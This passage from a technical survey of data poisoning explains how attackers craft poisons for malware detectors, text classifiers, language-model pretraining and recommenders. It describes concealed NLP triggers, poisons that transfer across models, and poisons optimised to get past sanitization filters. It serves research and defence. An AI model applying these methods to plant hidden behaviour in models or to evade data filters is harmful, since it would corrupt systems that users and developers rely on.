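| Values that occur together in harmless programs | 87 / 72 | 0 / 3 |

The choice of programs to poison also mattered. With randomly chosen programs, attacks using values that occur together succeeded only 47% and 7% of the time.

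Utomo and colleagues edited feature vectors rather than programs. Such experiments give an upper limit on what a real attacker can do. Every real poison has a feature vector, so an attacker who can choose any vector can do at least as much damage as one who must build a working file. If the best possible vectors fail, real files will fail too, although an experiment may not find the best vectors.

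A successful feature-space attack is weaker evidence because it can lose some of its effect when the feature vectors are turned into real inputs. The loss was small for Severi and colleagues' attacker, who searched only among features she could set, but the images for a frozen extractor lost most of the effect. Utomo and colleagues chose their 17 and 19 features with feasibility in mind, which makes their results more credible than those of an attack on all features. But their success rates assume that every poison and every malicious file can be given the exact trigger without side effects.

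These experiments also give the attacker a different kind of access from that of someone who submits files to a threat-intelligence platform. The person submitting files needs a working program, but an attacker who could tamper with the dataset both teams used would not, because it contains feature vectors.

### Gradients that must become words

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers, for each token and does all further computation on these embeddings. An attacker can calculate how her objective changes with an embedding, but a gradient step almost always produces an embedding that matches no token, so she has to round it to that of a real token.

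Suppose a token's embedding lies at 0 on a line and the nearest other token's embedding is at 1. If the attacker moves the embedding to 0.4, rounding to the nearest token returns it to 0, so the token doesn't change. If she moves it to 0.6, rounding takes it to 1, where the slope she measured at 0 may no longer apply.

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, gave an early demonstration of a way around this. They consider only replacements by real tokens. If $e$ is the current token's embedding and $e'$ a candidate's, the gradient predicts that the attacker's loss will change by

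$$(e' - e)^\top \nabla_e L_{adv}$$

Here $L_{adv}$ is the attacker's loss after one simulated training step on the poison. The formula quickly scores every token in the vocabulary, but it is only a local approximation, so the attacker calculates the actual loss for the 50 best candidates and keeps the best. The attacker replaces one token at a time and averages the gradient over several models so that the poisons work on newly trained models.

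In the main test, the attacker wanted a film-review classifier to label any review that mentions "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. Each poison started as a negative sentence about the film with a positive label. The attacker then replaced tokens until none from the title remained, so a search for the title would not find the poisons. Fifty poisons among 67,439 training examples made the classifier label 49% of negative test sentences about the film as positive, and its accuracy elsewhere fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. Poisons that kept the title made it label all of the negative test sentences about the film as positive.

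The replacements made the text strange. One poison begins "j flows brilliantly; a regret in injustice", and its positive label is plainly wrong, so this isn't a clean-label attack. Ranking the training examples by how improbable they were under a language model helped only modestly, because many genuine reviews are also oddly written. A defender who inspected the top 9% of this ranking would have found 18 of the 50 poisons.

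The method also worked on text generation, though less well. With 150 poisoned training examples, nearly 20% of a language model's continuations of "Apple iPhone" were negative.

Chan, Tay and colleagues (2020) use a method similar to decoder inversion in *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder*. They alter a sentence's vector inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses text and reconstructs it, and use the reconstruction as the poison. With 1% of the data poisoned, their backdoor succeeded more than 80% of the time.

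*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) used gradient-crafted text in the pre-training of language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, to let a dataset's owner prove that someone had trained on it. The owner picks a secret prompt and response made of random tokens, then crafts poisons whose gradients point the same way as the gradient of the secret pair. To make the poisons' tokens adjustable, the owner optimises a probability for every token at each position and feeds the model the weighted average of the token embeddings, then draws the actual tokens from the final probabilities.

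In Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments, the gradient-crafted poisons made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens and never contained the secret pair, yet newly trained models still ranked the response's tokens among their most likely predictions. For the largest model, the probability of this happening by chance was about $10^{-55}$. The poisons did not hurt performance on ordinary benchmarks, but they worked less well than inserting the secret pair itself. They were also gibberish, and a publicly available text-quality classifier flagged all of them, so the experiments don't show that such text can get through basic data cleaning.

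Editing documents might look less suspicious. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, use approximate influence functions to choose small edits to existing training documents. On CIFAR-10, they found that altering 0.2% of the images could compete with inserting explicit poisons. That result doesn't test the rounding step, because pixels can change gradually.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) directly compared two methods meant to stop competitors from training a "student" model on another model's written reasoning. The first used gradients to move the embeddings of the reasoning text in the direction that should most harm the student, kept them close to the originals, and rounded each to the nearest token. The second asked a language model to rewrite the reasoning. Both left the final answers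 correct, but rewriting harmed the students far more. With the best instructions, it cut their accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems to below 20%, a drop of up to 61 percentage points.

Ma and colleagues did not investigate the reason. Rounding may be partly responsible, since an embedding that stays close to its original often rounds back to the same token. A language model can also change whole steps of an argument and keep the text fluent, while the gradient method can only swap individual tokens. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* avoids rounding because a language model writes its training examples.

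## Transfer to models the attacker has not seen

Attackers usually compute a poison on a different model from the victim's, so a poison that is a valid input may still not work on the victim's model. The amount of the effect that transfers varies widely. Metagradient poisons still lowered accuracy to 82.6% under ordinary training, while polytope attacks almost never worked on GoogLeNet when the victim trained every layer.

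For indiscriminate attacks, Demontis and colleagues define transfer as the victim model's validation loss after training on poisons that the attacker made using a surrogate model. The definition also fits targeted attacks if the loss on the target replaces the validation loss, although most papers on targeted attacks report success rates instead.

### Three quantities behind transfer

Let $g$ be the hypergradient of the victim's validation loss at the poison's starting position $x$, and $\hat g$ the corresponding hypergradient for the surrogate. If the attacker moves the poison by a small amount $\delta$, the victim's loss becomes approximately

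$$L_{val}(x + \delta) \approx L_{val}(x) + \delta^\top g$$

The attacker doesn't know $g$, so she moves the poison in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss fastest. If she can move it a distance $\varepsilon$, then $\delta = \varepsilon\,\hat g / \lVert \hat g \rVert$, and the victim's loss rises by

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\lVert \hat g \rVert} = \varepsilon\,\lVert g \rVert \cos\varphi$$

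where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. The size $\lVert g \rVert$ depends only on the victim, and no choice of surrogate can change it. The cosine measures how well the surrogate stands in for the victim. If the victim's gradient has size 2 and the cosine is 0.3, a step of length 1 raises the loss by 0.6. An attacker who knew the victim's model would have gained 2. With a negative cosine, the poison would lower the victim's loss.

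This formula assumes a limit on the straight-line distance. If the limit applies to each feature separately, as it usually does for pixels, the best step moves every feature by the full amount. Only the signs of the surrogate's gradient then matter. Suppose the victim's gradient is (3, 1) and the surrogate's is (1, −2). The cosine between them is only 0.14, but a step of (1, −1) still gains 2 of the possible 4, because the surrogate has the right sign for the more important feature.

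Demontis and colleagues argue separately for the third quantity, the variance of the surrogate's loss surface, which does not follow from this formula. They imagine training the surrogate on many datasets from the same source and measuring how much the attacker's objective at a given point varies across them. If it varies a lot, the peak that gradient ascent finds on one dataset may not exist on another, and the poison may fail even against a victim model of the same type.

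Gradient sizes and variances are only comparable between models that use the same learning algorithm, while the cosine between two models' gradients can be compared across algorithms. A researcher with both models can calculate the cosine quickly, without running an attack, but the attacker can't because she doesn't have the victim's gradient.

Stronger regularisation doesn't always shrink the gradient used in poisoning, although Demontis and colleagues expect strongly regularised victims to have smaller gradients and so to suffer less. In the one-weight regression with the poison at 1, a penalty of $\lambda = 10$ reduced the weight's response to the poison from 0.24 to 0.09. But it also pulled the weight down to 0.43, and the validation loss is steeper that far from the best value of 1. The hypergradient therefore rose slightly, from 0.44 to 0.51. Shrinking it took a much stronger penalty,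 with $\lambda = 100$ bringing it down to 0.10.

The approximation is also reliable only when the poison moves a short distance or the curvature is slight, and poisons often move a long way. In some of Demontis and colleagues' experiments, poisons made on a surrogate did more damage than poisons made on the victim itself, which the formula rules out. They attribute the extra damage to smoother surrogates, on which gradient ascent is less likely to stop at a poor local maximum.

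### Linear models, small networks and random forests

Muñoz-González and colleagues ran the first systematic transfer tests for poisoning, on their spam and ransomware tasks. The attacker knew the 100 training examples but not the learning algorithm, and added up to 20 poisons. Poisons made on either of the two linear classifiers did about as much damage to the other. They damaged the small neural network less, though its error still rose noticeably. Transfer from the network to the linear classifiers was much weaker.

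In their test on handwritten digits, poisons made on logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network. Poisons made on the network affected logistic regression no more than random label flips did, probably because the changes to the images were tiny. This test is weak evidence about transfer, though, because even the ten poisons computed directly on the network did not significantly raise its error.

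Demontis and colleagues tested more models. One task was to tell the digit 8 from 9, with 500 training images and up to 125 poisons, a poison fraction of 20%. The surrogates were linear SVMs, SVMs with a Gaussian kernel, logistic regression and ridge classifiers, each in a strongly and a weakly regularised version. The victims also included a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, a convolutional network, and random forests. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. Its output changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient and a gradient attack can reach it only by transfer.

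When the attacker knew the victim model, poisoning did more damage to the weakly regularised version of all four algorithms. When the attacker had to use a surrogate, the best one usually had about as much regularisation as the victim, because its gradients were better aligned with the victim's. The exceptions were strongly regularised logistic and ridge surrogates, which seemed to transfer better to linear classifiers in general.

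In test-time attacks, by contrast, strongly regularised surrogates worked best on average, whatever the victim. Demontis and colleagues attribute the difference to variance. In a test-time attack, the surrogate's loss surface can change a great deal with its training data, so a smooth surrogate helps. The poisoning objective is fairly stable for most classifiers, perhaps because it sums the loss over a whole validation set, so alignment matters more. For SVM surrogates, higher variance was even associated with better transfer.

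The random forests were quite robust, and so were the neural networks when the surrogate was a strongly regularised linear model. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these victims have enough capacity to fit an odd training example without changing their other predictions. The images support this explanation, since poisons made on strongly regularised surrogates had large, visible alterations, while those made on weakly regularised ones had hardly changed.

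A second task was to tell the most photographed person in a set of celebrity pictures apart from five other people, using 300 training images. Poisoning again harmed weakly regularised victims more, and the difference was statistically significant for three of the four algorithms. On average, poisons made with strongly and weakly regularised surrogates did not differ significantly in how well they transferred, which Demontis and colleagues attribute to the small training sets.

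They advise an attacker to find out how strongly the victim regularises its model and to match that strength. She would need to know this in addition to which features the victim uses, which the experiments already assume she knows.

### What secrecy costs the attacker

Companies that sell malware detectors often keep some of the detectors' features secret, according to *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018). Most transfer tests don't account for this because they vary only the learning algorithm. FAIL stands for four things that can limit an attacker: the features she knows, the algorithm she knows, the instances (training examples) she has, and her leverage, meaning the features she can change.

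They tested these limits with StingRay, their own targeted clean-label attack. It selects base-class examples that resemble the target and gives each some of the target's features, while the attacker checks on a surrogate model whether the target's label has changed. For images, it changes pixels to bring each image closer to the target in the network's feature space, much like feature collision. For Android apps, it copies features such as permissions from a malicious target into harmless apps.

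The malware detector was a linear SVM with 545,333 features. The attacker wanted it to accept a particular malicious app and could add up to 425 poisoned training points, about 0.5% of the training set. With full knowledge, she succeeded in half of the 1,717 attempts, but when she knew only 20% or 60% of the features, she succeeded in at most 12%.

The linear approximation would not predict so large a drop. If the victim's gradient is spread evenly over all features, an attacker who sees a share $q$ of them can still reach a cosine of $\sqrt{q}$, or 0.77 for 60%. Success rates don't translate directly into gains in loss, and StingRay doesn't follow a gradient on this task, but the gap still suggests that hiding features does more than limit the directions in which the attacker can push. Suciu and colleagues found that a detector trained on the visible features approximated the real one very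 poorly, so the attacker was also wrong about the features she could see.

The attack also became less effective when the attacker didn't know the SVM's settings or had fewer of its training apps, but hidden features and limited leverage appeared to matter most. In the leverage tests, the attacker could change only the roughly 40% of features that come from the app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and components. Such changes are realistic. Suciu and colleagues built thousands of altered apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines. Among the altered apps whose originals still counted as harmless, 89% also counted as harmless.

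The results for an image network were different. When the attacker had full knowledge, StingRay succeeded against 70% of 100 targets, using 16 poisons on average. It did about as well when the attacker's network had fewer layers or fewer neurons than the victim's. Hiding 66% of each image from the attacker also made little difference. Limiting the part of the image the attacker could alter raised the success rate. Suciu and colleagues suggest that smaller changes made the poisons less conspicuous as a group.

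One attacker with more training images of her own did worse than another with fewer, probably because she more often chose base images that were missing from the victim's training set. A poison seems to work partly because the victim also trains on the original image it was made from.

In two further applications, limited control over the data seriously hindered even an attacker who knew everything about the model. The first used Twitter posts and public databases to predict which software vulnerabilities criminals would exploit. The attacker could post tweets but not edit the databases, and she succeeded only 6% of the time. The second predicted which organisations would suffer a data breach. The attacker succeeded 63% of the time when she could influence many of the records and 5% of the time when she could influence few.

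Most of these tests withheld one kind of knowledge from the attacker at a time. A real attacker may lack several kinds at once, which could make the attack even less effective.

### One benchmark for several attacks

Schwarzschild and colleagues' public benchmark includes victim models the attacker has not seen, and it lets readers compare attacks that earlier papers had tested under different rules. In the frozen-extractor test on CIFAR-10, the victim uses either the attacker's ResNet-18 or an unseen extractor, which is a VGG11 or a MobileNetV2. In the TinyImageNet version, the attacker makes 250 poisons on a VGG16 under the same pixel limit, and the unseen extractors are a ResNet-34 and a MobileNetV2. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

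| Attack | CIFAR-10, known extractor | CIFAR-10, unseen extractors | TinyImageNet, known extractor | TinyImageNet, unseen extractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 49 | 2 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 100 | 10.5 |

Bullseye Polytope has a large lead when the attacker knows the extractor, but it loses nearly all of that lead on extractors the attacker has not seen. The benchmark's appendix gives somewhat lower CIFAR-10 figures for the other two attacks, and they fall as steeply, from 16% to 3.5% for collision and from 24% to 4.5% for Convex Polytope. The unseen extractors were trained on the same images as the attacker's, so differences in architecture and random initial weights were enough to defeat most of the poisons.

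Gradient matching, the method of *Witches' Brew*, did better when the victim trained from random weights. Its poisons, crafted on a ResNet-18, succeeded in 45% of trials against the same architecture, 25% against a MobileNetV2 and 8% against a VGG11. Collision and the two polytope attacks did not exceed 3% on any of these networks. On TinyImageNet, where the attacker and the victim both used a VGG16, gradient matching succeeded in 32% of trials and Bullseye Polytope in 44%, but with only 25 trials each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

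Success also depends on details of training that an attacker might guess wrongly. In the recreated Convex Polytope experiment, pre-training with augmented data and plain gradient descent cut the success rate from 88% to 19% (12% according to the appendix). Schwarzschild and colleagues also changed other conditions one at a time:

- With augmented data and the Adam optimiser in pre-training, the success rate was 37%.
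- With a MobileNetV2 as the victim, it was 16%.
- With a mirror image of the target at test time, it was 40%.
- With pixel changes of at most 8 instead of 25.5, it was still 80%.

The attack was more successful when the extractor was trained on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10, and with CIFAR-100 it succeeded every time. A more realistic set-up therefore isn't always harder to attack, at least when the attacker knows the extractor.

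Using several architectures as surrogates recovered some of the lost transfer. The next table shows percentage success rates on unseen extractors in the CIFAR-10 benchmark, with more poisons.

| Attack | 50 poisons | 100 poisons | 250 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, one surrogate | 7 | 5 | 17 |
| Collision, several surrogates | 19.5 | 33 | 69 |
| Convex Polytope, one surrogate | 8 | 2.5 | 5 |
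| Convex Polytope, several surrogates | 22 | 28 | 37 |

A simple calculation shows why averaging over surrogates helps and where it stops helping. Suppose each model's gradient has one part that all models share and another part of its own, at right angles to everyone else's, and that any two models' gradients have a cosine of 0.3. The average gradient of $m$ surrogates then has the following cosine with the victim's gradient:

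$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3 + 0.7/m}}$$

Suppose the models' gradients have equal length and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.3. The similarity between the surrogates' average gradient and the victim's gradient is then 0.3 with one surrogate and 0.44 with four, and it can never exceed 0.55. Averaging cancels the features peculiar to each surrogate, but it can't add those peculiar to the victim. A surrogate that resembles the victim can add them, which fits the large gain against VGG11 in *Witches' Brew* when the attacker included VGG11 among the surrogates.

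When the attacker does know the extractor, using the ensemble makes the attack less successful. With 250 poisons, collision succeeded in 79% of trials, compared with 93% for poisons made on that extractor alone. 250 poisons is also a very large number for this benchmark, which has only 250 images per class. Schwarzschild and colleagues checked the first 100 Google Images results for each of the ten class names and found that no single source had supplied more than 14 of them.

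### Poisoning the worst nearby model

An attacker with a single surrogate model can also prepare for victim models that differ from it. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for recommender systems, which suggest films, books or places based on what other users liked. The attacker registers fake users and chooses the items they appear to like, so that the system recommends the attacker's target items to real users.

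Her loss $L_{atk}$ is low when the system recommends the target items, so here she minimises. A standard gradient attack trains a surrogate on the poisoned data, obtains weights $\theta^\star$, and adjusts the fake users to reduce $L_{atk}(\theta^\star)$. Xie and colleagues instead minimise the highest attack loss of any model within a distance $\varepsilon$ of those weights:

$$\max_{\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L_{atk}(\theta^\star + \Delta) \;\approx\; L_{atk}(\theta^\star) + \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_\theta L_{atk}(\theta^\star) \rVert$$

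The approximation again treats the loss as linear over a short distance. The second term measures sharpness, or how quickly the attack gets worse as the model changes. Suppose one set of fake users has an attack loss of 1.0 with a slope of 4, and another has a loss of 1.1 with a slope of 1. The first is better on the surrogate. But if the victim may differ from the surrogate by up to 0.1, the worst-case losses are 1.4 and 1.2, so the attacker should choose the second.

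Each round of the attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains the surrogate on the real and fake users.
2. She shifts its weights by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that makes the attack worse.
3. At the shifted weights, she computes the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the fake users' data.
4. She updates that data and rounds it, so that each fake user likes only the permitted number of items.

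This requires only one more backward pass per round than the standard attack.

Xie and colleagues prove an upper bound, made up of the two terms above and a curvature term, on the victim's attack loss. The proof assumes that the victim's weights lie within $\varepsilon$ of the surrogate's, which they argue is reasonable because recommender models all learn a vector for each user and each item from the same data. But many of these models predict a user's interest from the dot product of the two vectors, and rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged. Two models can therefore make identical predictions with weights that are far apart. The proof explains the idea behind the method, but the evidence that the method works comes from the experiments.

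The main experiment used ratings from 6,014 users of a film website. To promote five films, the attacker added fake users, equal in number to 1% of the real ones, each with at most 38 liked films. Her surrogate was WRMF, a model that learns user and item vectors by weighted least squares. BPR, one of the victims, learns such vectors from pairwise comparisons between items. The other three victims are networks that pass information along the graph of users and items. The table shows the percentage of real users who had at least one of the five films among their top 20 recommendations.

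| Victim | No attack | Standard attack | Sharpness-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF, same type as the surrogate | 6.1 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| BPR | 2.9 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| LightGCN | 4.2 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| SGL | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| SimGCL | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The method helped most on victims unlike the surrogate. The attack's effect roughly tripled on LightGCN and more than tripled on BPR, while the gain on WRMF was about the size of the variation between runs. The method also improved four other gradient attacks and worked on two other datasets. Even the improved attack reached only a few per cent of users. The distance $\varepsilon$ also needed tuning, because a very small distance reduced the method to the standard attack and with a very large one the shifted surrogate no longer resembled a working recommender.

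Changing the surrogate gave some further support for matching the surrogate to the victim. With LightGCN as the surrogate, the standard attack reached 5.3% of users on a LightGCN victim, up from 4.9%, but it did slightly worse on WRMF and BPR victims.

### Newer models and poisoned text

None of these experiments tested poisons crafted on a convolutional network against a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models and many image models. *CBV* (2026) comes closer to current systems by testing a clean-label attack on four vision-language models. It makes its poisons with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The attack succeeded more often than earlier clean-label methods on all four models and depended less on how similar the surrogate was to the victim. But because this is a backdoor attack, its success doesn't show that poisons without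 a trigger would transfer as well.

*Phantom Transfer* (February 2026) describes an attack that, unlike all the attacks above, uses no gradients. Its poisons are texts, and they worked across different families of language models. Researchers still debate why. If the texts hint at the unwanted behaviour through their meaning, any capable model might learn it, and no gradients would have to align. If the effect depends instead on statistical patterns particular to the model that wrote the texts, it should be strongest in close relatives of that model, and its success in other families is harder to explain.

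## Outlier filters and poisons optimised to pass them

A developer who distrusts the training data can remove suspicious examples before training, which is called data sanitization. This seems well suited to defending against indiscriminate attacks, because a few poisons can change a model's overall behaviour only if each has a strong effect. The positions with the strongest effect are often far from the clean data, like the poison at 11 in the nearest-centroid example.

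Suppose the developer discards every A-labelled point more than 3 from A's clean mean of 0. Three poisons at 3, which pass the filter, move the boundary only from 2 to 2.35, as before. To move it to 2.5, as the single poison at 11 did, the attacker needs five poisons at 3, which raises the poison fraction from 5% to 20%.

### Five ways to score an outlier

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five kinds of filter. Each gives every training point a score and discards the points with the highest scores, which in their tests meant 5% of each class. With $\mu_y$ as the mean of class $y$ in the training data, the filters work as follows:

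- The centre filter uses the distance to the class mean, $\lVert x - \mu_y \rVert$.
- The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two class means, with the score $|(\mu_+ - \mu_-)^\top (x - \mu_y)|$.
- The neighbour filter uses the distance to the fifth-nearest training point.
- The loss filter trains a model on all the data, poisons included, and uses each point's loss under that model.
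- The reconstruction filter finds the main directions in which the data vary and measures how much of a point they fail to reproduce.

The slab filter catches some poisons that the centre filter misses. Suppose inputs have 100 features that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. A typical clean point is then about 10 from its class mean, but only about 1 away in any single direction. A poison 10 from its class mean along the line between the two means passes the centre filter, but the slab filter detects it easily.

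### The worst case for a fixed filter

Testing a filter against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang instead calculate a limit on the damage from any attack that adds points, for a filter the attacker can't influence. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of points that pass the filter, $\varepsilon$ the number of poisons per clean point, and $L$ the average loss on the clean data. After training, the loss on the clean data is at most

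$$\min_w \left[ L(D_{tr}, w) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{F}} \ell(w; x, y) \right]$$

Losses are never negative, so the victim's loss on the clean data is at most its total loss on the clean data and poisons. Training minimises this total, so any other model $w$ has a total at least as high. For a given $w$, the total is highest when all the poisons sit at the permitted point that $w$ fits worst. This highest total is therefore an upper limit on the victim's loss on the clean data, and the $w$ that makes it smallest gives the tightest limit.

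For example, suppose some model has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on any permitted point. With 30 poisons per 100 clean points, the clean loss after any attack is at most 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09. An SVM's loss is at least 1 on every point it misclassifies, so its error rate on the clean data can't exceed 9%.

Steinhardt and colleagues find a good $w$ by repeatedly choosing the permitted point with the highest loss and adjusting the weights to fit it better. These points form an attack whose combined loss approaches the limit as the number of points grows.

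For the limit to hold, the loss on the clean training data must be close to the loss on new data, which requires enough data and a suitable penalty on the weights. The filter must not discard clean points that matter to the model. The loss must also be convex, because otherwise an attacker might steer training into a poor local minimum.

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested a combined centre and slab filter that used the true class means and discarded about 30% of the data. With 30 poisons per 100 clean points, the upper limit on an SVM's error was 7% for the digits 1 and 7, and 10% for the dog-and-fish task with Inception features. None of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4%. Text was much easier to attack. On IMDB film reviews, three poisons per 100 clean reviews raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant to whether a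 review is positive, and these irrelevant features give the attacker more room without helping to separate the classes.

In practice, a developer has to estimate the class means from data that may contain poisons, which lets the attacker move the filter. Suppose the filter on the line measures distance from the mean of all A-labelled points, and the clean A points all lie at 0. Three poisons at 3.9 pull this mean to 0.9, so they lie exactly 3 from it and pass. The boundary moves to 2.45, compared with 2.35 under the fixed filter. Five poisons at 4.5 move it to 2.75. Ten at 6 move it to 3.5, which no number of poisons could reach under that filter.

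The same thing happened with images. When the filter used means computed from the poisoned data, 30 poisons per 100 clean images raised the error to 40% on the digits and 22% on dogs and fish. The poisons shifted a class mean, which rotated the line between the means, so the slab filter accepted points far on the wrong side of the other class. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both tasks as safe with up to five poisons per 100 clean images.

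The calculation requires clean data, so a developer can't use it to certify a dataset that may already be poisoned. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it at the design stage to compare filters on datasets known to be clean.

### Why clusters of poisons look normal

Koh and colleagues tried to get past all five filters with three poisoned points for every 100 clean ones. They assumed the attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the victim's training procedure.

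The neighbour, loss and reconstruction filters are sensitive to small groups of points, so the attacker can evade them by concentrating the poisons in a few places. On the line, a lone poison at 11 is far from every other point. But if the attacker puts six poisons at 11, each has five neighbours at distance zero, and the neighbour filter keeps them all. They pull the mean of A to 4.1, past the mean of B. The model is also more likely to fit a cluster than a lone point, because fitting one member fits them all, and this lowers the scores that the loss filter assigns. If the cluster is large enough, it can become one of the main directions of variation that the reconstruction filter uses.

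Concentrating the poisons doesn't weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues prove that for a two-class SVM or logistic regression, any weights that a set of poisons can produce can also be produced by the same number or fewer placed at just two points, one for each label. The theorem assumes a fixed filter and a convex set of permitted points, meaning that any average of permitted points is also permitted. For an SVM, the result holds mainly because every poison that violates the margin contributes $-yx$ to the gradient of the loss, so moving all the poisons with one label to their average position leaves their total contribution unchanged. The attacker can add a little noise to each copy so that a developer can't remove the poisons by deleting exact duplicates.

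Clustering the poisoned points doesn't get them past the centre and slab filters, because there are too few poisons to move the class means much. But because the means are so stable, the attacker can predict which points the two filters will keep and restrict her optimisation to those points.

### Three attacks that include the filter

The influence attack applies gradient ascent with the inverse-Hessian formula to two poison points. After each step, the attacker moves any point that would fail the centre or slab filter to the nearest position that passes, and recalculates both filters. She relies on concentration to pass the other three filters.

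The KKT attack is named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which hold at the solution of an optimisation problem. The attacker first chooses "decoy" weights, a bad model she wants the victim to learn. She finds candidates by training on the clean data plus test examples with flipped labels. She then looks for two poison points whose gradients cancel the clean gradient at those weights, the same condition that Gradient Canceling later applied to neural networks. She knows roughly which weights the victim will learn, so she can also require the poisons to have a low loss under them, which helps them pass the loss filter. For an SVM and a fixed split of the poisons between the two labels, this is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly.

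The min-max attack adapts the algorithm behind the certified limit. It repeatedly adds the permitted point that the current model fits worst, choosing only from points with a low loss under the decoy weights. Without this restriction, the victim's model never fits the poisons well, so the loss filter removes many of them. The error on spam then reached only 10.0%.

The table shows the results for linear SVMs with three poisons per 100 clean examples. The spam detector was trained on 4,137 emails from Enron and the review classifier on 25,000 IMDB reviews. Koh and colleagues applied the five filters one at a time, and each error in the table is the lowest of the five results.

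| Attack | Error on spam (%) | Error on reviews (%) | Time to reach 17% error on spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisons | 2.9 | 11.9 | – |
| Influence | 18.3 | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5 | 27.8 | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7 | 29.2 | 28 minutes |

Recalculating the filters during the influence attack raised the model's error on spam by a few more points. The table's results for all three attacks leave out this step. The influence attack raised the error on dogs and fish from 1% to 8%, but had little effect on the digits 1 and 7, as expected from the certified limits.

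Word counts in text data must be whole numbers, and rounding can move a point that passed the centre filter far enough away that the filter rejects it. If 10,000 words each have a count of 0.01, the point's squared distance from zero is 1. Rounding each count to 1 with a probability of 0.01, and otherwise to 0, leaves about 100 words with a count of 1 and raises the squared distance to about 100. Koh and colleagues therefore limit the expected distance after rounding.

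The rounded poisons are valid lists of word counts, but they may not correspond to any sensible email, and a human inspector might see that their labels are wrong. The dog-and-fish poisons were feature vectors that did not have to correspond to any possible image. These results show that automatic filters fail, but a person reading the data might still notice a problem. Clean-label attacks would make human inspection less effective. In 2022, the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* listed indiscriminate clean-label attacks based on the bilevel problem among the few kinds of attack that sanitization had not yet mitigated.

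The loss filter was the hardest to pass without exact knowledge of the victim. When the victim made a single pass over the data instead of training fully, or used logistic loss instead of the SVM's loss, the attacks still worked against the other four filters but did much less damage under the loss filter.

A stronger penalty on the weights generally made the attack more damaging in these tests under the centre filter, although it had helped the victim in the logistic-regression tests, where the victim retuned it on trusted data. Koh and colleagues suggest that a strongly penalised model can't fit both the poisons and the clean data, so it makes more errors on the clean data. They kept the poisons fixed while varying the penalty, so the results don't show how the best attack for each setting would perform.

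The standard training losses also make poisoning easier. If a developer could directly minimise the number of errors, an attacker who controls 3% of the data could add only about 3 percentage points of error, at least on the training set. The SVM's loss has no upper limit, so a few badly fitted points can outweigh many clean ones. Losses with an upper limit might be more robust, but they are harder to minimise, and an attacker could exploit their local minima.

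### Filtering gradients instead of positions

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) looks for points that together pull the model in one direction. The defence trains a model, computes the gradient of the loss for each training point, and finds the direction in which these gradients vary most. It removes the points whose gradients extend furthest in that direction, retrains, and repeats until the variation falls below a threshold. A cluster of poisons increases this variation, so placing poisons close together no longer hides them.

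On the Enron data with 1% poisons, the error was 7.4% with Sever and between 13.4% and 20.5% with simpler filters. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that Sever's guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of features grows, if the clean gradients don't vary too widely. But the attacks they borrowed from Koh and colleagues were designed to pass older filters, and an attacker who optimised poisons against Sever might do better. Sever also did little against the valid-image poisons made by Gradient Canceling.

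### Why some datasets resist

The same attacks do far more damage on some datasets than on others, even without a filter. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, explain much of this difference with two ratios. They project the data onto the clean model's weights, measure the gap between the class means, and compare it with the spread within each class and with the width of the region where poisons may lie.

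For an SVM, the gap between the classes is 6.25 standard deviations and 23% of the permitted width on the digits 1 and 7, but only 1.18 standard deviations and 1% of the width on Enron. Adding three poisons per 100 clean examples raised the error by 2.4 percentage points on the digits and 31.9 on Enron. Centre and slab filters narrowed Enron's permitted region, so the gap rose to 11% of the width, but the classes were still just as poorly separated. The attack raised the error to 28.8% with the filters and 34.8% without them. Suya and colleagues regard these results as correlations, though in their theory for one-dimensional data the ratios have a causal role. They suggest that better features might protect a model by separating the classes more widely.

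### Poisons that resemble ordinary noise

In regression, the label is a number, so the attacker can adjust it gradually as well. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, from January 2026, makes the risk of detection part of the attacker's objective:

$$\alpha\,L(D_{val}, w^\star) - (1-\alpha)\,R(D_p)$$

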